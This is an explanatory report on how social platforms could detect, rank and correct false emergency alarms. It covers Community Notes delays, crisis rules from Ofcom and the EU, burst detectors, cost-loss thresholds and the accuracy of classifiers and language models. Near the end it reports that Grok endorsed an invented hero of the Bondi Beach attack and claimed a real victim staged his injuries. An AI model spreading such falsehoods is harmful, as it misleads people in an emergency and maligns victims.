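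AI note writers still need facts to cite. Their most common sources included Reuters, the BBC and fact-checking sites, which may have nothing about a false alarm in its first hour. AI writers might do better with fake pictures, since they flagged manipulated media in 39.4 percent of their notes, compared with 13.3 percent for human writers.

Full Fact worries that AI notes could overload the system, because AI accounts can write notes but cannot rate them. That could also discourage volunteers. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that people write more notes after X publishes one of theirs, but that X was publishing only about 10 percent of notes and the share was falling. Meta has told the Oversight Board that it does not plan to accept notes from AI accounts, though people may use AI to help write their own.

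Other proposals would change the approval step. The Epistemic Security Network's *Community disorder*, a briefing by Demos and Full Fact, concluded that notes on X were not effective on their own in a crisis like the Southport riots. The two organisations want a fast track in which outside experts help publish notes on urgent, harmful claims. Full Fact also proposes "Super Notes", in which generative AI would combine several unpublished notes on the same topic into one that raters are more likely to accept. Tech Policy Press' *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation* goes further and suggests that notes by certified fact-checkers could skip the vote.

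A fast track could remove most of the six-hour wait, but with less protection against mistakes. If a fast-tracked note wrongly tells people in a valley that their dam is safe, they may stay and drown. For false alarms, the best experts are probably those with direct knowledge, such as the dam's operator or the local fire service, because a general fact-checker would have to call them anyway. A fast track could also reduce trust in the notes, which de la Fuente and colleagues say people across the political spectrum trust partly because ordinary users write and approve them. A platform could limit that loss by labelling each fast-tracked note with the name of the organisation that approved it.

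Even a note added quickly comes too late for people who have already read the post and scrolled past it. Meta therefore sends a notification to anyone who reposted the post, commented on it, rated a note on it or asked for one. These notifications reach the people most likely to have spread the alarm, but not those who read the post without reacting. Platforms could notify many of those readers too. X's feed already filters out posts that a viewer has seen, so the company must keep some record of who has seen which posts.

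With τ = 6 and a lag of 15 hours, a message to earlier viewers could cover the 92 percent of exposures that a note on the post would miss, but it would come too late to change what people did at the time. For example, someone who left the valley at noon would learn at 3 a.m. the next day that the dam had been sound.

### The Oversight Board's advice on crises

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes. It later asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out if it expanded the notes abroad. The Board answered in March 2026 that Meta should not introduce them in countries experiencing a crisis or protracted conflict.

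One of its reasons was that delays may make notes inadequate as the main safeguard. It also warned that armed groups could manipulate the ratings, and that people who were unsafe or lacked a stable internet connection could not take part. Two rival groups might agree on a harmful note because both were hostile to a third.

The Board gave more weight to harm that notes might cause than to harm they might fail to prevent. A late note may fail to prevent harm, but it seldom makes a false alarm worse, so lateness is a better reason to add other measures than to switch notes off. Manipulated ratings are a stronger reason to withhold notes, because the manipulation could put a false correction on a true warning.

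The Board drew mostly on research about X, because Meta had given it only limited figures in confidence. The Board acknowledged that the two companies' platforms may differ. Its advice covers where to introduce notes, but not how Meta should run them when an emergency begins in a country that already has them, as with a false alarm in an American city. Meta told the Board that it had no provisions for adapting or suspending notes in a crisis.

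Meta said in its *Community Notes PAO* (2026) that it would implement the recommendation in part. It promised to consider the Board's criteria and keep the Board informed about the expansion. It mentioned possible delays around elections but made no specific commitment about crises. Meta still removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, which could include some false alarms, but someone must first establish that they are false.

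By July 2026 Meta was beginning to test notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Venezuela and Nicaragua, according to Meta's *Community Notes*. A visible note does not reduce a post's distribution on Meta's platforms, so the ranker can keep recommending a false alarm after users have corrected it. Reels and stories are not eligible for notes, so a false alarm that spreads as a short video on Instagram may never get one.

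## Deciding when an emergency mode starts and ends

A correction to a false alarm usually arrives after most of its readers have seen it, so a platform that wants to limit the alarm's spread has to act before anyone knows the facts. An emergency mode is a temporary set of changes to ranking and sharing for a particular emergency. Someone has to decide when it starts, which places and subjects it covers, and when it ends.

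An emergency mode could start when many people in one place seem to believe they are in danger and nobody with direct knowledge has confirmed or denied it. This test is more useful than the usual meaning of "emergency" because it treats false alarms and true warnings alike. A rule that waited for a confirmed attack would never have switched the mode on for Oxford Street, where there was no gunman.

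### Who declares the emergency

The platform is in the best position to act quickly, since it holds the posts and controls the ranker. It also has reasons to hesitate. People use a feed more in a crisis, and any change to what they see can bring complaints of political bias.

Public authorities often know more about the danger than platforms do. A weather service can forecast where a storm will hit, and the police can say whether they have found a gunman. But authorities also make mistakes, as Hawaii's false missile alert showed, and a government that can declare an emergency may be tempted to do so to suppress criticism.

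A regulator is more independent of both, but usually slower. The British communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to block a service or cut off its income. In *Online Safety Act*, an October letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) acknowledged that this process would not be particularly quick even if Parliament relaxed the conditions. He suggested that the committee consider a new power to make a platform take interim action in urgent cases, with limits and safeguards.

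Ministers already have a weaker power. If they reasonably believe there is a threat to public health, public safety or national security, they can direct Ofcom to make platforms publish a statement about what they are doing in response. This power does not force platforms to change their feeds.

An automatic detector can react within minutes, at any hour, but it makes mistakes that a person would spot at once. It is probably best to let the detector start a mild emergency mode briefly in a small area, and have staff on duty confirm or cancel it. Staff can then use facts from the police or the operator of a dam to decide when to end it.

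### How a detector notices a burst

The simplest detectors count posts about a subject from one area and compare the count with what is normal for that place and time. A common measure is:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the number of posts in the latest period, μ (mu) is the average number, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the number normally varies. Suppose a town averages 4 posts mentioning gunshots every five minutes, with a standard deviation of 2. If 40 appear in five minutes, z is 18, so the count is far above its normal range.

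Even a strict detector will make mistakes if it covers enough places. Say a platform follows 20 subjects in each of 1,000 towns and checks every five minutes. That makes 5.76 million checks a day. If the detector triggers by chance once in a million checks, there will be about six mistaken triggers a day. If there are also two real alarms a day and it catches both, about three-quarters of its triggers will be wrong.

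Football matches and viral jokes are harder to handle because they cause real bursts of posts. When a striker scores, thousands of people post at the same moment, many from one neighbourhood, using words such as "shot" and "attack". A joke about an explosion can spread just as fast. Counting these words doesn't show what people mean by them, so a detector needs other clues.

| Clue | Alarm | Football match | Viral joke |
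|---|---|---|---|
| Where the posts come from | Often one area at first | The stadium, plus television viewers everywhere | Usually no particular place |
| Timing | Seldom predictable, except for some weather | On the fixture list | Unpredictable |
| Early posts | Many people describing what they see or hear | Many people reacting to the same event | Mostly copies of one post |
| Other evidence | Emergency calls or sensor readings | Usually none | Usually none |

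Each of these clues can mislead. A detector that ignored stadiums on match days would miss a crush in the stands. A celebrity's warning, like a joke, produces mostly copies of one post. On Oxford Street, a comparison with ordinary Fridays would also have been misleading, because Black Friday brings far more shoppers and posts.

A language model can sort many of these posts by meaning, as simpler classifiers did before it. In *Earthquake Shakes Twitter Users* (2010), Sakaki, Okazaki and Matsuo trained one such classifier to separate tweets reporting an earthquake from tweets merely mentioning earthquakes. They treated each tweet in the first group as a sensor reading and detected 96 percent of Japanese earthquakes of intensity 3 or more on the national scale.

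"Earthquake Shakes Twitter Users" (2010) treats each user as a sensor and assumes that the sensors are independent. That is nearly true of people who feel the ground shake at the same time, but not of people who repeat a rumour about gunfire. If 500 accounts repost one frightened person's message, there is still only one witness. A detector should therefore count only separate first-hand reports when estimating how strong the evidence is, though reposts still matter for measuring how fast the alarm is spreading.

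Requiring confirmation from outside the platform would avoid some mistakes but not all, and it can make an exaggerated alarm look official. In December 2016 Facebook activated Safety Check, a tool for telling friends that you are safe, for an "explosion" in Bangkok. The tool relied on a third party to confirm an incident and on local users to be posting about it. A protester had thrown large firecrackers, and the Safety Check page also displayed a news link that led to coverage of a deadly bombing in 2015.

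A detector that starts an emergency mode needs to find places where people are acting as if they were in danger. It does not need to be sure whether the danger is real, and no detector based on posts can be. Changes that would seriously hinder a true warning are too strong for it to switch on automatically.

A detector also needs a higher threshold for starting the mode than for stopping it, because with a single threshold the mode would switch on and off as the count moved around that value. It might start the mode when posts reach ten times their normal rate in two consecutive periods, and suggest stopping when they stay below twice the normal rate for an hour. Jon Kleinberg's 2002 model of bursts deals with the same problem by penalizing each switch to a busier state, so that a brief spike does not count as a burst.

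Posting rates show when an emergency begins better than they show when it ends. After a hurricane cuts power and phone lines, posts may fall most in the places with the worst damage. After a false alarm, people may keep discussing it for hours, as Londoners did over the supposed bombs in Aldgate. A low posting rate should prompt someone to check whether the emergency mode is still needed, but should not end it automatically.

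### Ofcom's crisis measures

The UK now has official guidance on how platforms should prepare for a crisis. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that host users' posts to protect everyone from illegal content and under-18s from harmful content (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). Ofcom's codes of practice recommend ways to do this.

Ofcom consulted on crisis measures in June 2025 as part of a larger package, then dealt with them early because of concern about the riots that followed the Southport attack. It announced its decision on 9 June 2026. The measures came into force on 2 November, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's record of the changes.

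The Illegal Content Codes are not compulsory. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal Content Codes* says that a platform may use other methods if it can show that they work equally well. A platform that follows the codes counts as having met the corresponding duties. Departing from the codes does not in itself break the law, but courts and Ofcom must take them into account where relevant.

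Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) defines a crisis as an "extraordinary situation" that seriously threatens public safety in the UK. The threat must also be highly likely to have resulted from, or to cause, a significant increase in certain kinds of content on the platform. A local crisis can qualify, as can an event abroad that threatens public safety in the UK.

The measures apply to large platforms with a medium risk of the listed harms and to platforms of any size with a high risk. Each platform should write an internal protocol that names the signs of a crisis it will watch for. Ofcom suggests using information from the police, civil contingency bodies, charities, news reports and other platforms, as well as any rise in complaints or rule-breaking posts. It does not set numerical thresholds, so two platforms could reach different decisions about the same events.

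Once a platform decides that a crisis is happening or likely, it should deploy a response team "as soon as reasonably practicable". The team should include people senior enough to make decisions quickly. Ofcom's examples of the team's possible tasks include bringing in more moderators, updating their guidance, and searching trending posts or keywords for illegal material. A platform could also change its ranking, but none of the examples mentions this.

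Large platforms should also have a dedicated channel for the police to contact them about the crisis. Ofcom's *Draft amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* (2026) calls for this channel only once the platform has decided that a crisis is occurring or likely. The police might therefore have to use ordinary contacts to give the platform the information that would lead to that decision. Setting up the channel beforehand would save time, which matters when a false alarm lasts only an hour.

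After the crisis, the platform should record its main decisions and assess whether the protocol worked. Ofcom suggests checking whether particular signs, such as news reports alone, led the platform to act in time. The platform does not have to publish the protocol or the analysis, but Ofcom can ask to see the analysis.

The platform must do this analysis after 90 days if the crisis has not ended by then. Ofcom's explanation says the crisis protocol should stop at that point and the platform should deal with anything longer through its normal operations. In the explanation, the 90 days start when the platform decides there is a crisis, but in the draft code they start when the crisis began. A platform that took a week to recognise a crisis would have a week less under the code.

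### Why most false alarms fall outside

Ofcom's list of relevant illegal content covers terrorism, hate, foreign interference, and a combined category of harassment, stalking, threats and abuse. For children, it covers abuse, hate and violent content. A false alarm posted by someone who believes it, such as "there's a gunman in Selfridges, get out", doesn't fall into any of these categories.

Some false alarms could still fall within the measures. A foreign government might plant one, or a post might use a made-up attack to stir up hatred of Muslims. A graphic fake video of people dying could count as violent content harmful to children. Sending a message known to be false can be a crime under the Online Safety Act if the sender intends to cause real psychological or physical harm, but Ofcom does not list that offence among the kinds of illegal content for a crisis.

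Even if hateful posts about an alarm led a platform to declare a crisis, the protocol would cover those posts and any crimes people used the platform to commit. It would not require the platform to do anything about the sincere warnings that started the alarm.

During the consultation, several organisations, including Full Fact and Demos, asked Ofcom to extend the definition to environmental disasters and pandemics, or to address misinformation in the measures. Ofcom replied that its codes exist to help platforms meet their duties on illegal content and content harmful to children. It said that covering disasters with no direct link to such content, or misinformation that is neither illegal nor harmful to children under the Act, would go beyond its remit. Parliament would therefore have to change the Act before Ofcom could write measures for most false alarms.

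The other part of Ofcom's package that might affect rankers is also limited to illegal content. Ofcom's *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025) announced proposals to stop such content from going viral, and the law firm Bates Wells described one of them as keeping it out of users' suggested feeds. The government laid the resulting changes before Parliament on 16 November 2026. The minister's statement introducing them, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), mentions action to remove illegal content from children's recommender feeds but does not mention adults' feeds. Whether or not the changes cover adults' feeds, a false alarm that is legal would stay in the feed.

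### The EU's crisis powers

The EU's Digital Services Act defines a crisis more broadly. Under Article 36, a crisis occurs when extraordinary circumstances lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. Examples in the Act's preamble include armed conflict, terrorism, pandemics and natural disasters such as earthquakes and hurricanes. The threat does not have to involve illegal content, so Article 36 could in principle cover false alarms made in good faith.

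The European Commission can act only after the European Board for Digital Services, which represents the national regulators, recommends it. The Commission can then order very large platforms to assess whether their services are contributing significantly to the threat, take proportionate measures against any such contribution, and report on the results. The platforms choose the measures, which can include changes to ranking. The Commission must publish its decision.

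An order under Article 36 can last up to three months. The Commission can end it early or, on the Board's recommendation, extend it by up to three more months. Article 36 applies only to platforms and search engines that at least about 10 percent of the EU's population use each month, so an order could not cover a false alarm on a small local forum. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of covered services in August 2026.

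Article 48 provides for voluntary protocols that the Commission, platforms and authorities agree in advance. The protocols can include showing official information prominently, naming a contact person at each platform, and assigning more staff to complaints and moderation. Each protocol must state what counts as the crisis, who does what, how to decide when the measures start and how long they last. It must also protect fundamental rights and require a public report afterwards. The Act limits the measures to the time strictly necessary, but sets no maximum duration for the protocols.

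Article 48 suits false alarms better because the participants can settle the details before an emergency, but a platform can refuse to take part.

By the end of 2025 the Commission had not used Article 36 or put an Article 48 protocol into operation. When Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the Commission instead sent X a formal request for information and urged national governments to coordinate their responses. Article 36 requires a recommendation from the Board, which did not exist until February 2024. In November 2025 the Commission announced plans for a protocol on incidents and crises, mainly to help authorities respond together to large information operations.

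### What the platforms have published

Meta created its Crisis Policy Protocol after the Oversight Board criticised how the company had handled Donald Trump's accounts in 2021. Meta uses the protocol to judge whether there is a risk of imminent harm and to choose temporary changes in response. It has published an outline of the protocol, but not criteria detailed enough for an outsider to predict when Meta will activate it.

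The Oversight Board's April 2025 decision, *Posts Supporting UK Riots*, found that Meta had acted too slowly in the British riots of 2024. The case concerned three Facebook posts. One encouraged people to attack mosques, and the other two were apparently AI-generated images hostile to Muslims. Meta had activated the protocol and then, on 6 August, designated the UK a high-risk location. By then, all three posts were already up, and it was eight days after the Southport attack and a week after the first riot.

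The Board told Meta to identify core criteria that would be enough to activate the protocol immediately. This would leave staff less room to debate whether events were serious enough while posts spread. It would also make failures easier to see, since an auditor could compare when the criteria were met with when Meta acted.

A procedure that took days to respond to widely reported riots would have little chance of responding in time to a false alarm that ends the same afternoon. The posts in that case were not false alarms, however, and a riot gives a platform more evidence than a rumour of gunfire does.

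Twitter, now X, published a crisis misinformation policy in May 2022. The policy defined a crisis as a widespread threat to life, physical safety, health or basic subsistence, and focused first on the war in Ukraine. Twitter said it would stop recommending a claim once it had evidence from sources such as journalists and humanitarian organisations that the claim might be misleading. Such evidence may take hours to appear. The policy predates Elon Musk's purchase of the company, and X did not answer when Amnesty International asked about its emergency measures in 2025.

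TikTok's 2024 guidelines made unverified information about an emergency or unfolding event ineligible for the main recommendation feed at any time, so moderators could act on a single post without waiting for the company to declare a crisis. They still had to recognise that an event was unfolding and that the post was about it. Such a rule could also hold back true warnings that had not yet been verified.

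In 2018 YouTube said that after a major news event it would show links to news articles in search results, with a reminder that the facts could change quickly. It also has a panel that gathers videos from established news organisations. These features depend on journalists having reported something, and YouTube has not published the threshold at which they appear.

### Choosing the area, the topic and the end

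An emergency mode should normally cover the places where people might act on an alarm, plus enough of the surrounding area to allow for errors in the platform's location data. It might also apply to posts from elsewhere that mention those places, because someone in another city can repeat the warning to people at the scene. Switching on the mode for a whole country because of a scare in one street would affect millions of people with no connection to it.

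The mode's topic needs to be defined with similar care. Limiting it to "gunfire near Oxford Circus" would leave most posts unaffected, but would miss the claims people made about a bomb and a lorry during the same scare. The mode could instead cover any claim of immediate danger in the area. It should not cover everything people say about the police, since criticism of their response is not an alarm.

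The safest way to end an emergency mode is to have it expire at a fixed time unless somebody renews it. If staff forget, the feed returns to normal. A mode that runs until somebody cancels it can outlast its purpose by months without anyone deciding it should. Each renewal should require a reason, and the standard for that reason should rise the longer the mode lasts.

The existing rules fit emergencies of different lengths unevenly.

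| | False gunfire report, 90 minutes | Hurricane, several days | War, several months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's measures | Only if linked to a significant rise in the listed content | The same; the storm alone is not enough | Only if it also threatens public safety in the UK, and for up to 90 days |
| Article 36 | Too local, and over before the procedure could finish | Possible if it threatens a significant part of the EU | Possible for three months, with an extension of up to three more |
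| Suggested expiry for a platform's own mode | 30 minutes | 24 hours | A few hours for each attack or evacuation |

On Oxford Street, the earliest known posts reporting gunfire appeared at 16:43, so a detector that needed two five-minute periods of heavy posting might have started emergency mode at about 16:55, five minutes before Olly Murs's warning. The mode would have come up for renewal at 17:25, and staff would have renewed it because the police had just said they were responding as if to terrorism. By the next renewal, at 17:55, the police had found no trace of a gunman, but people were still sheltering. Staff could have renewed it once more and ended it when the police finished their operation at 18:04.

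Ending the mode at that point could have returned alarms from 17:00 to people's feeds that evening, because X's 2025 code allowed the feed to recommend posts for up to 48 hours. Before switching the mode off, a platform should block the alarms it now knows to be false from recommendations until they are too old to be recommended. This restriction applies to individual posts, so it can continue after the area has gone back to normal.

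A hurricane gives much more warning. The platform can use the weather service's forecast to start the mode before the storm arrives and move the area it covers as the forecast changes. Article 36 is less suited to this, since it applies where a crisis "has occurred". During the storm, separate rumours about dams, looting or shelters will begin and end at different times. Once engineers have inspected a dam, staff can close that case while keeping the mode on for the rest of the area. Flooding may go on for days after the wind drops, so the end of the flood warnings is a better signal for ending the mode than the end of the storm.

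An emergency mode risks becoming permanent during a war. EU lawmakers added Article 36 during the negotiations on the Act in 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, but that war has lasted far longer than even an extended order would have. For a conflict of that length, a platform will need permanent staff and rules, and can keep the emergency mode for particular events such as a missile strike on a city. People in a city under regular attack need true warnings quickly every time, so slowing all unconfirmed alarms for months would put them at greater risk.

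Meta's response to the war between Israel and Hamas shows how temporary settings can persist. After 7 October 2023, Meta made its automated systems more likely to remove posts that might break its rules. The Oversight Board reported that Meta had not restored the earlier settings by 11 December, and that the stricter ones had increased the risk of removing posts that broke no rules, including evidence of what was happening to civilians.

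## Deciding how far to recommend an alarm nobody can yet check

Once an emergency mode is running, the platform still has to decide who should see each alarm. Recommending every alarm to everyone spreads the false ones, but if the platform recommends none, people in danger may miss a true warning. It can treat users differently, because a post about a failing dam matters far more to people living below the dam than to people in another country.

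### Weighing a true warning against a false one

Let p be the probability that the alarm is true, B the benefit to a viewer of seeing it if it is true, and H the harm of seeing it if it is false. On average, the viewer gains pB and loses (1 − p)H, so the platform should recommend the alarm if:

pB > (1 − p)H

Rearranging this gives a threshold for p:

p > H / (H + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. If a true warning does nine times as much good as a false one does harm, the threshold is 10 percent.

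Weather forecasters use an equivalent rule called the cost-loss rule. Someone can pay a cost C to protect themselves or risk a loss L, and protection is worthwhile on average if p exceeds C/L. A person who acts on a false alarm wastes C, so H = C. A person who acts on a true warning pays C but avoids L, so B = L − C. Putting these into the formula gives H / (H + B) = C/L.

Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. Each time six villagers run to the boy's aid, they lose an hour's work, worth $60 in total, and a wolf would kill sheep worth $600. C/L is 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, even though up to nine in ten of his warnings might then be false.

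Ratios this low are common for real hazards, so a warning that is probably false can still be worth giving. *GenCast* (2023), a paper about an AI weather model, gives 0.01 to 0.2 as typical of severe weather. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74 percent of tornado warnings in the United States over a five-year period were false alarms.

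### A worked example

Suppose someone posts that a dam is failing, and the platform estimates a 5 percent chance that this is true. The values of B and H below are invented.

| Viewer | B | H | Threshold for p | Average result at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the valley below the dam | 50 | 1 | 2% | Gain of 1.55 |
| Far away | 0.1 | 1 | 91% | Loss of 0.945 |

For someone in the valley, the average result is 0.05 × 50 − 0.95 × 1 = 1.55. The platform should recommend the post in the valley but not elsewhere, where people could still find it by searching or by following its author.

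Suppose that 10,000 users live in the valley and a million live elsewhere. If the platform had to make the same choice for everyone, the loss of 945,000 would outweigh the gain of 15,500, and the platform would withhold the warning from the people who might drown. Deciding separately for each group avoids this.

The platform needs only a rough estimate of p in this example, because any value between 2 and 91 percent leads to the same decision. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares ways of combining probability estimates, explains that an error matters only if it leads to a different action. Estimating 5 percent when the true figure is 20 percent would not change the decision, but estimating 1 percent when it is 3 percent would leave the valley without a warning it should have had.

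### Testing the example

Platforms often don't know exactly where a user is. If someone has a 40 percent chance of being in the valley, B averages about 20 for that person and the threshold is 4.7 percent, so the platform should recommend the alarm. If the chance is 30 percent, the threshold is 6.2 percent and the platform should not recommend it. If p rose to 20 percent, anyone with more than about an 8 percent chance of being in the valley should see the post. Platforms should therefore recommend an alarm over a wider area as it becomes more credible.

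Distance also isn't a perfect guide to who needs to know. A woman in another city may have a father in the valley who only looks at his phone when she rings him. If B is 10 for her, her threshold is about 9 percent, so she would not get the recommendation at 5 percent but would at 10. The platform may not know that she has family there, although following several accounts in the valley would be a clue.

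The most serious objection to the example is that a false alarm can hurt people nearby, as it did on Oxford Street. Hoax emergency calls can also bring armed police. Education Week's *‘Swatting’ Hoaxes Disrupt Schools Across the Country* (2022) reports that an officer in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed an innocent man after such a call in 2017. If H for people nearby exceeds about 2.6, the platform should not recommend the 5 percent alarm to anyone. If H were 10, for example, the threshold for people nearby would be 17 percent.

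H must therefore depend on the danger and the place. People can drive out of a valley fairly safely with an hour to spare, but they could be crushed running for the exits of a packed department store. The formula also treats each viewer separately, whereas crushes happen because many people move at once. A platform could allow for this by raising H as more people in a crowded place see the alarm. It could also lower B once a siren has sounded, since most people would already know.

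The remaining problem is that p is itself an estimate. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) applies the cost-loss threshold only to a perfectly calibrated forecast. If a platform's estimates are calibrated, about one in 20 of the alarms it rates at 5 percent will turn out to be true. A platform can check this only by recording its estimates and comparing them with what happened.

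### Where the estimate can come from

A sensible starting point is the base rate, the share of similar past alarms that turned out to be true. It can be very uncertain. In the threads that Zubiaga and colleagues collected, 70 percent of the resolved rumours were true, but the share among all rumours would be 48 percent if the unresolved ones were all false and 79 percent if they were all true.

These figures come mostly from real emergencies, so they would not suit an alarm in an otherwise quiet town. Zubiaga and colleagues picked their candidates from widely retweeted posts, with a minimum as high as 100 retweets for the largest events, so rumours that died out quickly are missing. A platform would do better to keep its own records for each kind of danger, including alarms that hardly spread.

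Base rates can also change quickly. The Educator's School Safety Network, an American non-profit, counted 446 false reports of active shooters at schools in the 2022–23 school year and 124 in 2024–25. If there had been 40 real shootings each year, a report of a gunman would have had about an 8 percent chance of being true in 2022–23 and a 24 percent chance in 2024–25. The network relies on media reports, so some of its figures may also reflect changes in what journalists think is worth covering.

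Independent eyewitnesses can raise the estimate a lot. Suppose a first-hand report is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each independent report then triples the odds that the danger is real. Starting from 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, one report raises p to 14 percent, a second to 32 percent and a third to 59 percent. If the second and third people are only repeating the first, p should stay at 14 percent.

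It is often hard to tell whether reports are independent. On Oxford Street, many people honestly reported a danger because they had all seen the same crowd running. In the American campus hoaxes of August 2025, callers to police near two universities reportedly used the same script as in earlier calls, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports*. Several calls that share a script amount to one source.

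Even identifying a first-hand report can be difficult. Zubiaga and colleagues paid annotators to categorize the evidence each tweet gave, including first-hand experience. Individual judgments agreed with the majority 75 percent of the time for tweets that started threads, but only 58 percent for replies.

Sensors and official feeds can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose a gauge below the dam would show a rise in 95 percent of real failures and stay flat 99 percent of the time when the dam was sound. If it stays flat, p falls from 5 percent to about 0.3 percent, and the platform should stop recommending the alarm even in the valley. This assumes that the gauge is working and the water has had time to reach it.

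Officials can be wrong too, as with Hawaii's missile alert. Nautilus reports that in 2021, subscribers to a Texas alert system received three warnings that Chucky, the killer doll from the horror films, was on the loose. An official alert may also depend on the claim a platform is trying to check. Tuquero (2025) recounts in *Villanova University was targeted by ‘swatting’* that the university's alert followed the hoax calls. A platform that counted the alert as separate confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice.

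### What classifiers can tell in the first hour

Researchers have been training software to detect rumours for more than a decade. *RumorGuard* (Xia and Jia, 2026) describes one of the newest systems, which examines a post together with its replies. It correctly classified about 88 percent of the posts in two old Twitter collections as true rumours, false rumours, unverified rumours or non-rumours. But it was relatively inaccurate when it had only the original post, as was every rival system tested, and it improved as comments arrived. Some of that improvement may come from replies posted after somebody had debunked the rumour.

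Zeng, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent*, gave three language models only the first post about each claim. The models' macro-F1 scores, which average performance on rumours and non-rumours and have a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.38 to 0.60 across four collections. The researchers' own method, which can wait for more posts, scored 0.65 on PHEME, a collection of breaking-news threads.

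Detectors did worse on new events. Those trained on collections from before the COVID-19 pandemic scored between 0.32 and 0.55 on tweets about it. The language models were small or inexpensive, so larger ones might do better. *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (2026) also reports poor results with simple prompts, with language models recognising between 16 and 42 percent of the rumours in five PHEME events.

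A classifier that scores higher on PHEME would not necessarily help estimate p, because a rumour in that dataset may be true. Correctly labelling the dam post a rumour shows only that nobody has confirmed it, which the platform already knew.

### Language models with access to the news

A language model can also compare a claim with the available evidence. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,392 claims about news events from November 2025. The best models judged about 80 percent of the claims correctly when they had evidence available up to the day of the event, but the best score was 56 percent when all the evidence was from three or more days before.

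The researchers also tested whether models would answer "ambiguous" when they lacked evidence. With only the early evidence, that was the right answer for 84 percent of the claims. Some models gave it often, but Llama 3.3 70B kept choosing "real" or "fake" and was right only 24 percent of the time. No model scored above the 84 percent it would have got by answering "ambiguous" every time. An alarm's first hour probably falls between these two conditions, because the event has begun but there may be no reports of it yet.

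Chatbots that search the web answer questions about the news very well once journalists have reported it. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six of them multiple-choice questions based on that day's BBC reporting, and the best four answered more than 90 percent correctly. When the researchers added a false detail to the questions, models that had scored 88 to 96 percent fell to between 19 and 70 percent. Someone who asks during a false alarm where the gunman in Selfridges is also includes a false detail, because the question assumes there is a gunman. More than 70 percent of all errors occurred because the chatbot failed to find the right source, which would be a bigger problem when no such source exists.

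X users already ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, to check posts, and it usually answers within about a minute. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examines 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a true or false verdict, it judged 51.4 percent of the posts to be true. The paper also cites an earlier comparison in which Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3 percent). Grok's result is respectable, but the comparison also shows that trained fact-checkers often disagree.

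After the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, Grok both repeated a false story and dismissed a true one. It credited an invented man with tackling a gunman. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported that the name came from a website registered on the day of the attack. Grok also claimed that a real victim had staged his injuries, according to The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*. A platform that relied on that second claim would have held back a true report.

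Most of these tests used models that are now outdated, and none covered false alarms separately. Newer models will probably interpret evidence better, but they cannot use an inspection report that nobody has written yet. In the first hour, they may be more useful for narrower tasks, such as detecting that 40 apparent witnesses are repeating one person's words.

A platform that uses a classifier needs to know how often it labels true warnings as false. Suppose a classifier is right 80 percent of the time about both true warnings and false alarms, and 50 of every 1,000 alarms are true. It would label 760 of the false alarms as false, along with 10 of the true warnings. An alarm with that label has only a 1.3 percent chance of being true, which is below the valley's 2 percent threshold, so under the rule the platform would withhold all 770, including a fifth of the true warnings.

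With B = 50, each person in the valley loses 500 units from those ten missed warnings and gains 760 from the withheld false alarms. If B were 100, the loss would be 1,000, and the platform should ignore the classifier. Whoever chooses B therefore also decides how many true warnings the platform may miss.

### Whether repeated false alarms make people ignore later warnings

If people stop believing warnings after too many false alarms, each false alarm does more harm than the example assumed. Roulston and Smith added this "cry wolf" effect to the cost-loss rule. In their simplest version, the share of people who obey a warning equals the probability at which forecasters issue it, so more people obey when forecasters wait for a higher probability. If protection costs almost nothing compared with the loss, this effect raises the best threshold for warning from near zero to about 58 percent.

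That figure depends on an assumed effect and on every forecast probability being equally common. Roulston and Smith found that when dangers are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces average costs by less than 5 percent, because forecasters are hardly ever sure enough to issue a warning.

Evidence about real warnings is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by Simmons and Sutter, compared American regions with different false alarm ratios, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. Trainor and colleagues cite work by the same two economists that linked high ratios to a 29 to 40 percent increase in deaths and injuries. However, the casualty records don't show whether people had ignored the warnings.

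Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within a month of severe weather about what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. But the actual ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, so it is unclear how the ratio could have changed their behaviour. People also disagreed widely about what counted as a false alarm.

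Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether residents of the south-eastern United States took protective action. Residents who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take it. Residents also thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they were.

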